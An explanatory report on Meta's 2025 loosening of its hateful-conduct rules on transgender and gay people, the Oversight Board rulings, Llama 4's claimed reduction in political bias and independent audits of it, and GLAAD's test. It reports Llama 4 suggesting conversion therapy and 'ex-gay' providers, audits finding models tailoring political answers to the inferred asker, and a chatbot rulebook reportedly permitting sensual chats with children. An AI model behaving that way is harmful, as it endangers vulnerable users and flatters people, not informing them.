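# Meta in 2025: political bias in Llama, rules on speech about transgender people, and the Starbuck settlement

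## The January 2025 change to Meta's rules on speech about transgender and gay people

Meta Platforms is the US company that owns Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp. On January 7, 2025, it loosened its rules on what users may post about transgender and gay people. Later that year it released the Llama 4 AI models, which it described as less left-leaning than their predecessors, and settled a lawsuit with the conservative activist Robby Starbuck by making him an adviser on AI bias. GLAAD, a US LGBTQ media advocacy organisation, argued that these steps made Meta's products less accurate and less safe. Meta said it was allowing mainstream debate and removing bias.

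Meta's posting rules tell moderators and automated filters which posts to take down. Meta AI, the chatbot in WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram and on the web, ran on Llama 4 from April 2025. Llama is Meta's family of language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to produce text of their own. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned. The chatbot's answers depend on how Meta trained and instructed the model, so a new posting rule does not by itself change them. The rules could still affect later models, because Meta trains AI on users' public posts. GLAAD's *2026 Social Media Safety Index* warns that hateful posts left up could pass their bias on to those models, though GLAAD presents this as a risk and has not measured it in Llama.

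### The wording before and after January 7

The rules are Meta's Hateful Conduct policy, which was called "hate speech" until that day. They cover direct attacks on people, rather than on concepts or institutions, over a protected characteristic such as race, religion, disability, sexual orientation or gender identity. Tier 1 covers the attacks Meta considers most severe, and Tier 2 covers the rest. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* page shows the current text and a marked-up comparison with the older version. The date of the changes comes from *Meta removes many hate speech protections* by Matti Schneider (2025), who logged them for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks platforms' terms.

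| Subject | Until January 7, 2025 | From January 7, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental illness | Ban on calling a protected group "mentally ill", "crazy" or "insane" | Ban kept, except for allegations "based on gender or sexual orientation" |
| Transgender people as "it" | On the list of banned dehumanising comparisons | Off the list |
| Denial of existence | Ban on claims that a protected group does not or should not exist | No such rule |
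| Exclusion from spaces | Exception for gender-based exclusion from health and support groups | Exception extended to restrooms, sports and specific schools |
| Exclusion from jobs | Ban on calls to limit a group's part in the labour market | Exception for gender limits on military, police and teaching jobs, and for the same limits on gay people if the argument is religious |
| Contempt | Ban on "I hate", "I don't like", "disgusting" and similar | Specific ban only on expressions that a group causes sickness, such as "make me vomit" |

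The mental illness clause drew the most attention. Meta justifies it by "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality", and by the casual use of words like "weird". The exception is selective, because Meta made none for religion or nationality, which are also subjects of political argument. As worded, it does cover everyone, since men, women and straight people also have a gender and a sexual orientation. But a user may write that gay people are mentally ill and not that Catholics are, a difference that a general principle of free expression would not produce.

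Critics also objected to the word "transgenderism," which Meta had used in the rules themselves. They regard it as a coinage that makes being transgender sound like an ideology.

The effect of deleting the "it" example is harder to determine from the policy text alone. Schneider lists the deleted entries as speech that Meta now allows, which is right for only some of them. Meta moved the example of comparing Black people to farm equipment to its ban on harmful stereotypes, and it kept allegations that a group are violent criminals in Tier 1 under a new heading. It did not move the "it" example to another clause, however, and internal guidance published that week by the newsletter Platformer included a post calling a trans person "it" among the permitted examples. Training material for moderators obtained by The Intercept also listed "Gays are freaks" and "Trans people are immoral" as acceptable,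 although the older policy had banned calling a protected group "freaks".

Meta's January change loosened its rules on calls for exclusion less than it appeared to. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds but which reviews its content decisions separately, reported in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) that unpublished guidance had already told reviewers to leave up calls to exclude people from sports on the basis of gender. Before the change, only specialist teams inside Meta could allow calls to exclude people from bathrooms on that basis. In January Meta published both exceptions and let ordinary reviewers apply the one for bathrooms.

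Meta still bans users from attacking people over their gender identity or sexual orientation by using slurs, comparing them to animals, microbes or monsters, calling them sexual predators or paedophiles, or wishing them disease or death. It also still bans insults about stupidity, cowardice, worthlessness or ugliness, general calls for exclusion such as "No X allowed!", and content that offers services to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. But it deleted its explanation for having the policy, which was that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote offline violence.

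### The arguments on each side

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (2025), said in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, a video released on the day of the change, that it was time to "get back to our roots around free expression" and that governments and legacy media had "pushed to censor more and more". Zuckerberg called restrictions on topics like immigration and gender "out of touch with mainstream discourse". Joel Kaplan, the chief global affairs officer, argued in a post the same day that people should be able to say on Meta's platforms what they can say on television or on the floor of Congress. Both also said that automated enforcement had taken down too many harmless posts.

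Free-speech groups mostly liked the package. FIRE, a US group, said the changes closely matched its own recommendations. David Inserra (2025), a fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the changes "praiseworthy" in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, partly because they loosened limits on "important social speech." The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had a more mixed response. It supported more freedom of expression on platforms whatever the political motive, and noted that wrongful removals had hit LGBTQ content heavily (EFF, 2025). But on January 9 it separately criticized the rewritten Hateful Conduct policy.

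Gender-critical supporters, who hold that sex rather than gender identity should decide certain questions, had made their case to the Oversight Board some months earlier. In comments collected in the Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), a writer from Germany wanted to remain able to "call biological men what they are", and an American wrote that "no one should be compelled to use any language against their will". These comments concern the use of pronouns and predate the January text, so they are evidence of what people wanted from Meta rather than of their reaction to the text.

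GLAAD objected that Meta now expressly allowed anti-LGBTQ speech, and called the policy's use of the words "transgenderism" and "homosexuality" "shocking red flags". It considers "homosexuality" outdated and pathologising. Medical classifications contradict the claim Meta chose to permit, that being gay or transgender is a mental illness. The American Psychiatric Association dropped homosexuality from its manual of mental disorders in 1973, and the World Health Organization moved its diagnosis for transgender people out of the chapter on mental disorders in the edition of its disease classification adopted in 2019. Meta employees protested against the new rules inside the company, 404 Media reported that week.

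Zuckerberg's argument is much stronger for some clauses than for others. Bathroom access and eligibility for sports competitions are contested policy questions, and a platform that removed one side would distort public debate. But calling a group of people mentally ill is a statement about the people rather than about policy. Such statements do occur in religious and political speech, as Meta says, but so do many of the insults that Meta still removes.

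### Two videos before the Oversight Board

The Board had picked two cases in August 2024, before the rules changed, about posts shared in the United States that year. According to The Washington Post's *Anti-trans posts pass muster under Meta’s new hate-speech rules* (2025), Kaplan and Nick Clegg, then also a senior Meta executive, took the unusual step of telling the Board that the cases were particularly sensitive, but did not tell it how to rule. The Board published its decisions on April 23, 2025.

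In the first video, on Facebook, a woman confronts a transgender woman in a women's bathroom at a US university and films the exchange. The caption describes the transgender woman as a "male student who thinks he's a girl". The post had about 43,000 views, and nine users reported it. The second video, on Instagram, shows a transgender girl winning a state-level track championship race while some spectators express disapproval. Its caption names the athlete, who was under 18, and calls her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". The post had about 140,000 views and one report. Meta left both posts up.

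A majority of the Oversight Board upheld that choice. All members agreed that neither post broke the new Hateful Conduct policy, but they disagreed about whether the posts broke the old one. The majority held that saying a particular person only "thinks" she is a girl does not amount to the categorical claim that transgender people do not exist, and that neither post called for anybody to be removed from a bathroom or a race. The minority read the captions as describing every transgender identity as a delusion, and so as both denying that transgender people exist and calling for their exclusion.

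The deeper disagreement was about harm. The majority applied international free-expression standards, which allow restrictions only when speech is directly and immediately connected to the threat, and found no likely or imminent violence or discrimination. It added that suppressing speech tends to drive people with hateful views to platforms where they mostly meet each other. Some members of the majority thought that Meta was free to adopt a stricter rule on misgendering but that human rights law did not require it to. The minority gave more weight to context, citing FBI figures in which more than 20% of US hate crimes in 2023 had an anti-LGBTQ motive, and the Board's own research linking the account behind both posts to several instances of harassment and threats. It thought only removal would have been enough.

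Meta's separate Bullying and Harassment policy, which it did not revise in January, mattered more for the people in the videos. It bars misgendering of private individuals, but an adult who is misgendered must report the post themselves. The woman in the bathroom had not done so, and Meta told the Board that it would have found a violation if she had. Minors do not need to report for themselves unless Meta classes them as "voluntary public figures". Meta put the athlete in that class because she had once spoken to a school newspaper about her transition. The whole Board thought this a poor reason, but the majority still considered her a voluntary public figure because she had chosen to compete at state level after earlier press attention. The minority objected that this leaves a child to choose between giving up her sport and putting up with harassment. GLAAD sided with the minority on this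 policy.

So the ruling is not a verdict on the January rewrite. Meta's changes made no difference to the outcome, and neither post alleged mental illness in so many words. The Board dealt with the rewrite in its comments and recommendations instead. It said Meta had announced the changes "hastily", with no public account of any prior human rights review, and asked it to:

- identify how the changes may harm LGBTQ people, including minors, act on the risks and report publicly every six months;
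- take "transgenderism" out of the policy, for which the Board suggested "discourse about gender identity and sexual orientation";
- let users name a connected account that can report bullying on their behalf;
- make sure that, when many people report one post, the target's own report does not get lost.

The Board can bind Meta on individual posts but not on policy. On its case page *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), updated on June 20, 2025, Meta promised to assess the feasibility of all four requests. It said it had assessed the risks before January 7 and had counted user reports and its other policies as safeguards, but it did not publish that assessment. On "transgenderism", it replied that clarity may sometimes require language that some people find offensive. This argument is weak, because the Board's substitute is no less clear. In its March 2026 progress report, Meta was still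 assessing the human rights request and the wording.

### Evidence on effects

Meta reports fewer wrongful removals. US enforcement mistakes have fallen by more than 75% since the effort began, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to posts that break its rules. Prevalence was steady across most problem areas in late 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). One exception was bullying and harassment on Facebook, which Meta said had increased in the third quarter of 2025. In a passage quoted by The Post Millennial, Meta attributed the increase largely to changes in reviewer training, which affect how reviewers label samples.

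These measures cannot settle GLAAD's complaint, because Meta calculates them using the rules in force at the time. A post calling gay people mentally ill counted towards prevalence in December 2024 but not after the rules changed in January. Removing such a post after the change would count as an enforcement mistake. If the amount of abuse had stayed the same, the narrower rules should have lowered the prevalence of hateful conduct somewhat. A flat figure is therefore compatible with some increase in the speech that critics worry about, though nobody outside Meta can say how much.

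In a June 2026 study, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that researches online abuse, looked at comments aimed at US lawmakers. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the study found threats and racist and gendered abuse, including incitement against President Trump, rose after Meta eased its moderation. Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". The study covers politicians, not LGBTQ users, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of Meta's decisions from those of a heated political year. Threats of violence were also against the rules throughout. If Meta did cause the rise, weaker enforcement is a likelier cause than the rewritten clauses, since Meta also cut back automated detection of less severe violations in January 2025.

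The advocacy groups GLAAD, UltraViolet and All Out surveyed more than 7,000 people in 86 countries for *Make Meta Safe*, published in June 2025. GLAAD reports that 92% felt less protected from harmful content, 77% felt less safe expressing themselves freely, and 72% had witnessed harmful content in their feeds. The respondents were mostly women and LGBTQ people, so the percentages do not describe Meta's users in general. They also rely on people's memory of how things were before, because there was no earlier round of the survey to compare. The survey is decent evidence that many people in the affected groups felt the change, but it is a poor measure of how far abuse rose.

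GLAAD's best-known measure is its yearly Social Media Safety Index, which marks six platforms out of 100.

| Platform | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 56 | 56 |
| Instagram | 45 | 41 |
| Facebook | 45 | 40 |
| Threads | 40 | 39 |
| YouTube | 41 | 30 |
| X | 30 | 29 |

The scores are based on 14 indicators of policies and product features, which cover data privacy and workforce diversity as well as hate speech. They can show whether a company has made or withdrawn a written commitment, but not how often moderators enforce a rule or how much abuse users encounter. For example, X scores one point below YouTube in 2026, but this is little evidence of what transgender users experience on either platform.

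The index does not measure the effect of the January change very well either. GLAAD gave letter grades until 2024, when Facebook, Instagram and Threads all got an F. It then switched to numbers because, as TheWrap quotes its social media director, Jenni Olson, every platform would otherwise have failed again. The method also changed, so the 2025 scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones, as The Boston Globe's *Major social media platforms fail to protect LGBTQ users* notes. There is therefore no before-and-after figure for January 2025. The further drop in 2026 cannot provide one, since the new wording was already in place when GLAAD scored the platforms in 2025. GLAAD attributes the 2026 declines to various factors. For YouTube, it names a retreat from publishing workforce diversity numbers, and it reports that Meta has effectively stopped publishing such data on LGBTQ employees.

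GLAAD complains that Meta removes too much as well as too little, which bears on Meta's promise of more speech for everyone. For months in late 2024, Meta hid posts with hashtags such as #lesbian from teenagers' searches under a policy on sexually suggestive content. In November 2026, according to The Advocate's *GLAAD launches campaign urging Meta to stop censoring LGBTQ+ accounts* (2026), GLAAD backed a petition after Meta had deleted several LGBTQ accounts that year. These few accounts do not establish a general pattern, but Meta's average error rates do not rule one out, because Meta does not break them down by who wrote the post.

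### The wording in force in late 2026

Meta's policy page in late 2026 keeps all the January 2025 permissions in the table above. Meta still allows allegations of mental illness or abnormality based on gender or sexual orientation, and the sentence allowing them still contains the word "transgenderism", more than a year and a half after the Board asked for its removal. Meta has not restored the rule against denying a group's existence. Gender identity remains a protected characteristic at Meta, while YouTube dropped it from its own list in 2025. Meta also still bans offering services to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, though it enforces this rule only when it has additional information or context.

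## Llama 4 and the April 2025 claim to have reduced left-leaning bias

On April 5, 2025, three months after the rule change, Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and the larger Maverick. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), deals mostly with cost, image understanding and long documents, but a short passage near the end is headed "Addressing bias in LLMs" (large language models). There Meta wrote that all leading models "historically have leaned left when it comes to debated political and social topics", and attributed this to the types of training data available on the internet. Its goal was to remove bias and make sure that Llama could "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue".

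### The three figures

Meta gave three results:

- **Refusals.** Llama 4 declined fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, against 7% for Llama 3.3, its predecessor.
- **Unequal refusals.** Cases in which the model answered one side of a debate and declined the matching request from the other made up less than 1% on a set of debated questions. Meta called this "dramatically more balanced" but gave no earlier figure.
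- **Strong political lean.** Llama 4 gave answers with a strong lean at half the rate of Llama 3.3, and at a rate comparable to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Meta gave neither rate.

Meta did not publish the prompts, how many it used, or its rules for scoring an answer as strongly leaning. It also did not say whether it tested Scout or Maverick, which version of Grok it used, or whether the strongly leaning answers leaned left or right. Meta did not mention gender or sexual orientation in the passage, so the figures are not evidence of how Llama 4 answers questions about transgender people. Other developers have disclosed more. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, for example, describes how the company put together its prompts and which kinds of bias it scored.

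Meta was right to report both a refusal rate and a rate of unequal refusals, because a refusal rate alone does not measure bias. In an invented example, two models each receive 100 pairs of prompts, and each pair asks for the same help from opposite political sides. The first model refuses both prompts in 7 pairs. Its refusal rate is 7% (14 of 200 prompts), but it refuses both sides equally. The second model refuses only one prompt in each of 4 pairs. Its refusal rate is 2%, but 4% of its pairs are unequal, and if all four refused prompts are from the conservative side, it is the more biased model.

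The figure for strong lean needs a similar breakdown, which Meta did not provide. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an older model gives 20 strongly leaning answers out of 200 and its successor gives 10. The rate has halved in every one of these cases:

| Model | Strongly left | Strongly right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Successor, same mix | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Successor, even split | 5 | 5 | 10 |
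| Successor, left only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Successor, mostly right | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The count also leaves out mild leanings, so the successor's other 190 answers could all lean slightly left without changing the result. Meta probably removed mainly left-leaning answers, as its description of the problem suggests, but the figure would be the same if it had not.

### How a developer can change political answers

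Vaibhav Srivastav of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, described the main methods in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). Before training, a developer chooses which texts to include and how much weight to give each source. In post-training, after the model has learned from most of the text, the developer adjusts how it responds, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. The developer can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

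Meta described Llama 4's training data only in outline, as public and licensed material, public Facebook and Instagram posts, and people's conversations with Meta AI. The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores the company's openness about Llama 4. It gives Meta no credit for disclosing the mix of subject areas, how it processed the data, or what instructions it gave to people who wrote training examples. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Meta cut back sources it considered left-leaning. The main training data could not have included the posts that Meta began to allow in January 2025, because Llama 4's knowledge ends in August 2024.

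Internet text also explains only part of the lean. For *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), David Rozado asked models for policy recommendations for the United States and had another language model label the results as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Base models, which have not gone through post-training, already produced mostly left-leaning recommendations. All the chat models did too, generally with a stronger skew. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), by Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, found that models offered only through companies' own services averaged 4.54 on a measure of cultural progressivism, against 2.58 for models with downloadable weights. The researchers suspect that safety-oriented post-training explains the gap. Neither comparison isolates the cause, since the models also differ in other ways. But if post-training adds to the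 lean, some of what Meta blamed on the internet comes from developers' own choices.

Meta described three stages of Maverick's post-training. It first trained the model lightly on example answers, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, and finally trained it lightly on preferred and rejected answers. Meta also removed more than half of the examples because they were too easy. It intended these steps to improve reasoning, coding and conversation. Meta did not explain which step reduced political lean, or what it rewarded as a good answer on topics such as abortion.

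Meta was much more open about the system prompt. Its developer page, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, suggests one for Llama 4 to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. The prompt's guidance on tone ends with "do not refuse political prompts. You can help users express their opinion." Under the prompt, the model must never "lecture people to be nicer or more inclusive", and it need not be respectful when a user asks for something rude. It should avoid phrases that imply moral superiority, such as "it's unethical to" and "it's important to".

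These instructions fit the lower refusal rate, but they do little to make the model present both sides. They don't ask for balance or opposing views, and a user who wants a one-sided essay should get one. Only the line about inclusiveness has an obvious political association, because appeals to inclusion in the United States come mostly from the left. The software developer Simon Willison observed in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that prompts like this sometimes reveal how a model behaved after raw training. If this one does, Llama 4 still refused and moralised more than Meta wanted.

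The prompt is a template that outside developers can rewrite or leave out, and it does not show what instructions Meta gave its own chatbot. Meta did not say whether it used the prompt when it measured the three figures. If it did, one line of text could account for part of the fall in refusals.

### Did leading models lean left?

Meta's premise that language models lean left is well supported for recent models. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) surveys the research and finds mild to strong left-leaning bias in most leading models, especially on polarised topics. The paper criticises some of the studies' methods but considers the number of studies with the same result convincing.

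Some of the best evidence of bias comes from asking people to rate models' answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then rated the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, which covered topics such as transgender rights and the death penalty, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. The study measures perception, and Hall concedes that an answer can be correct without seeming neutral, but Democrats had no partisan reason to see a left-wing slant.

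Meta compared Llama 4 with xAI's Grok, but respondents in the study rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning of the eight companies', after OpenAI's. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Grok was the most left-slanted of the major models in a further round in late summer 2025. He also discloses there that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters. Musk promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, so the comparison was useful for Meta's image, but it did not prove that Llama 4 was neutral. Harrison gives no separate score for Meta's models.

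An early version of LLaMA was an exception to the claim about all leading models. In 2023, as Axios points out, Feng and colleagues found that it gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers of the models they tested, while ChatGPT gave the most left-leaning ones. That finding is now mostly of historical interest, since Meta trained Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 on different data and added extensive post-training. Feng and colleagues also used the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with an economic axis and a social one, and a model that scores as authoritarian on it may simply be giving socially traditional answers. When Sakhawat and colleagues compared the Political Compass with another questionnaire across 26 newer models, its social axis had almost no correlation with attitudes to state authority (0.05) and a fairly strong negative one with cultural progressivism (−0.64).

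### Independent tests of Llama 4

Llama 4 also leans left on questionnaires, but less than its rivals. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gives six models' scores on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, from −2 (furthest left) to +2 (furthest right). Llama 4 Maverick averaged −0.42. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between −1.10 and −1.18, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 scored −1.23. This is the clearest outside support for Meta's claim, but the comparison doesn't include Llama 3.3, so it cannot show that anything changed between versions.

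The same audit also found that Maverick's moderation was limited. Maverick and the other five models each answered more like Democrats at least 75% of the time on 293 survey questions that clearly divide Democrats from Republicans. Their answers shifted when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, and across the six models, they accommodated the right eight times as much as the left. A default score therefore depends partly on the model's inference about who is asking, and models may respond to a plain questionnaire as if it came from a left-leaning researcher.

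Sakhawat and colleagues gave each of 26 models three questionnaires ten times. About 96% of the models fell in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass, and none fell on the economic right. Llama 4 Maverick was notably consistent, and on one questionnaire its scores varied less from run to run than those of any other model the researchers list. Its position is therefore unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs.

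Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* comes closest to a comparison over time. Researchers at the Washington think tank gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, including the free version of Llama, and compared the results with Rozado's from 2024. Only Grok had moved noticeably to the right, and one quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". The researchers found no evidence that the other mainstream chatbots had become meaningfully more conservative. This is some evidence against a large shift in Llama, but it does not refute Meta's claim, because the researchers pressed a chatbot up to five more times if it declined to choose an answer. A model that normally sets out both sides may still pick the left-wing option when forced to choose.

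A test by Anthropic, the competitor that makes the Claude models, is closer to ordinary use and far less flattering. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, asking for persuasive essays, analysis, jokes and other responses from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* defines a pair as even-handed if the grader gave a probability above one half that both answers were similarly helpful. Anthropic separately counted refusals and answers that acknowledged opposing views.

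| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers with opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Llama 4 scored well below the other five models on even-handedness, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and GPT-5 at 89%. It also had the highest refusal rate, 9%, even though Anthropic ran it with its system prompt. That rate does not disprove Meta's figure of below 2%, because the prompts were different and a request for a partisan joke may trigger more refusals than a plain question. The gap with Grok is harder to reconcile with Meta's account, though Grok 4 came out after Meta made its comparison.

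The 66% figure warrants caution because Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, used its own model as the grader, and could not configure all the models in the same way. Hall objects to this kind of self-assessment in general, arguing that a model may miss its own biases and that AI graders often disagree with the public about slant. Anthropic did publish its prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat its test, unlike Meta's.

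Anthropic also had GPT-5 regrade a sample, and the two graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer only said the issue was complex, or in which one side got clearly weaker arguments. Claude marked such pairs down. A vague reply like this might pass as an answer in a narrow count of refusals, so Meta's figure for unequal refusals could be accurate even if one side got much less help. Readers cannot tell from the 66% which side that was. Llama 4 may well have milder default opinions than its rivals but serve the two sides less equally.

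Tests of GPT-5.5 in 2026 showed how much the choice of prompts matters. The Washington Post reported that the model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a replication in which removing the newspaper's 30-word limit cut the share to 62%, and removing its other instructions cut it to 34%. Without questions about fringe positions, such as conquering territory for resources, it was 15.8%. Meta's halving of strong lean could be real on its own prompts but much smaller, or larger, on someone else's.

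### The objections to Meta's approach

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Axios that the announcement was "a pretty blatant ideological play" for the Trump administration's favour. The timing and the comparison with Grok make that plausible, although the federal order against "woke AI" came only in July. But a company can fix a real fault for political reasons, and Meta's motive does not affect the evidence that models lean left.

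Jesse Dodge, a senior researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, questioned why Meta would advertise fewer refusals, since refusals help make a model usable for many people. He is right about requests such as those for help with violence, but his argument is less convincing for political debate, where refusing to set out the case for or against gun control protects nobody. Anthropic also treats refusals of harmless political requests as a fault. But some debated topics also involve false medical claims, and GLAAD told Axios that Llama 4 had already brought up conversion therapy in some answers.

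404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* objected to what Meta counted as bias. A great deal of research has found that AI systems discriminate by race, gender and nationality, but Meta's passage on bias covers only political lean. Working on political lean does not stop Meta from working on discrimination, but it reported no results on discrimination, and a model can be fair to both parties on tax policy while still giving demeaning answers about a minority. This is the strongest of the three objections. The headline is more debatable, because Llama 4 may have moved to the right of Llama 3.3 but still scores left of centre on the questionnaires.

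Meta's final aim of "eliminating overall bias" is probably out of reach. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argues that true political neutrality is impossible and that developers can only approximate it. On that view, Meta would have to state which approximation it wants and how it measures success, but its April announcement stated only which approximation it wants.

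### From Llama to Muse

Meta has since moved on to a new family of models, Muse. Its *Llama 4* page for developers now lists Muse Spark 1.2, Muse Spark 1.1 and Muse Glimmer ahead of the Llama models. The page has Llama 4's scores for coding, image understanding and long documents, but no rates of refusal or political lean for either family. It is therefore unclear whether Meta has measured Muse as it measured Llama 4, and its promise to drive the rate of strong lean "further down" remains hard to check. Anthropic, by comparison, runs its test before each model launch and reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

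Outside tests do not provide the missing information. The 2026 audits that cover Meta tested Llama 4, and none of the six chatbots the Washington Post tested was from Meta.

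## GLAAD's conversion therapy test and the dispute over presenting both sides

GLAAD's test of Llama 4 was much narrower than the audits of political lean. It covered only conversion therapy, meaning attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. GLAAD's Jenni Olson saw Meta's promise to present both sides of contentious issues as a red flag, so the group tested the model on a subject that GLAAD already worked on. It published the result on April 21, 2025, about two weeks after Meta released the model.

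### What GLAAD asked and what Llama 4 answered

*Build for Everyone*, GLAAD's 2026 report on AI, includes the test as a case study. GLAAD prompted Llama 4 about "unwanted same-sex attraction". Promoters of conversion therapy use this phrase, partly to get around bans on the practice, but people struggling with being gay also use it, so a vulnerable user might realistically type it. Llama 4 replied, "If you're looking for specific therapeutic approaches, some individuals explore: Conversion therapy." It also recommended several providers, according to a GLAAD post quoted in The Advocate's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy* (2025).

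Olson gave a fuller account in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It*. The model gave a good first answer, which described conversion therapy as harmful, told the user that being LGBT is okay, and suggested resources such as GLAAD and the Trevor Project, a suicide prevention charity for young LGBTQ people. In response to the second and third prompts, the model suggested conversion therapy and pointed to "ex-gay" organisations, which tell people that they can stop being gay.

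Llama 4's answer included a warning that many professionals "criticise this approach due to potential harm", according to Gay Express' *Meta Under Fire After AI Recommends ‘Conversion Therapy’* (2025). GLAAD's written case study omits this warning, so the answer was somewhat better than the case study suggests. But the warning presents the profession as divided, when the major US medical and mental health organisations have condemned conversion therapy. A user who contacted one of the providers would hear only the provider's side.

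Olson does not make clear whether the second and third prompts were follow-ups in one conversation or each began a new one. If they were follow-ups, the model may have changed its answer because the user seemed unsatisfied with the first one. If they began new conversations, chance could explain the difference, because a language model picks its words partly at random.

GLAAD referred to "a series of tests" but did not report how many it ran. If it had made three separate attempts and two had produced bad answers, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate of bad answers would run from about 9% to 99%. The test shows that Llama 4 could give this answer to a plausible question, which is reason enough for a developer to investigate, but it doesn't show how often users would have seen it.

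It also doesn't show that Meta's new approach was the cause. GLAAD reported no results for Llama 3.3 or for rival models on the same prompt. Much of the online text that uses the phrase "unwanted same-sex attraction" probably comes from promoters of conversion therapy, and a model trained on that text could link the two regardless of its developer's views on balance. Google has had a related problem, which Meta's April policy cannot have caused. Just Tech's *Anti-Transgender Disinformation in the Age of Algorithmic Search Summaries* describes an AI-generated summary on the long-term effects of transitioning that drew mostly on medical literature and government agencies. The summary also used material from the American College of Pediatricians, a group that promotes conversion therapy for gay and transgender children.

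Still, "some individuals explore" is wording one might expect from a model that Meta wanted to respond to different viewpoints "without passing judgment". Running the same prompt a few hundred times on Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 would have been an easy way to test whether the policy mattered. Anyone can still do this, since Meta released the weights of both models, though the results might differ from those of the Meta AI chatbot, which has its own instructions.

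Axios, which first reported the finding, published no reply from Meta to GLAAD, and GLAAD's 2026 report mentions neither a reply nor a fix. In July 2026, Olson said of the behaviour, "We don't know if it still is." GLAAD has not reported repeating the test on Meta's newer Muse models.

### Whether the answer broke Meta's rules

GLAAD says Meta's AI violated the company's own policies, because Meta bans the promotion of conversion therapy. The company introduced that rule in 2020, when it extended an existing ban on advertisements for the practice to all content that directly promoted it, The Verge reported at the time. Tara Hopkins, a public policy director at Instagram, called the update a ban on "the promotion of conversion therapy services".

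Meta's current, narrower rule bars users from posting content "explicitly providing or offering to provide products or services" that aim to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity. A user would probably not break it by writing that some people explore conversion therapy, but might by posting a list of providers, although the providers would be the ones making the offer.

It is also unclear whether the rule covers a chatbot. GLAAD has some support in Meta's *Community Standards*, which apply "to all types of content, including AI-generated content". But this could mean only that users may not post forbidden material even if software made it. The conversion therapy rule comes under the heading "Do not post", in a policy that names Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A private exchange with Meta AI is not a post, and people also use the chatbot in WhatsApp, which the policy does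 not name.

In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta had a separate rulebook for its chatbots. Global News carried the Reuters account under the title *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rulebook ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors what to accept from the company's AI products when building and training them. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic.

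Meta bars users from making unsupported claims that one race is less intelligent than another, but under its rulebook the chatbot could make that argument about Black people on request, Global News reported. Meta evidently did not hold its chatbot to every rule it set for users, which weakens GLAAD's claim of a clear violation.

The rulebook also barred definitive healthcare advice with language such as "I recommend". The phrase "some individuals explore" was probably acceptable under that rule, since it doesn't explicitly recommend anything. The rule is flawed because someone who asks for help and receives a list of options is likely to treat the list as advice, even without the words "I recommend".

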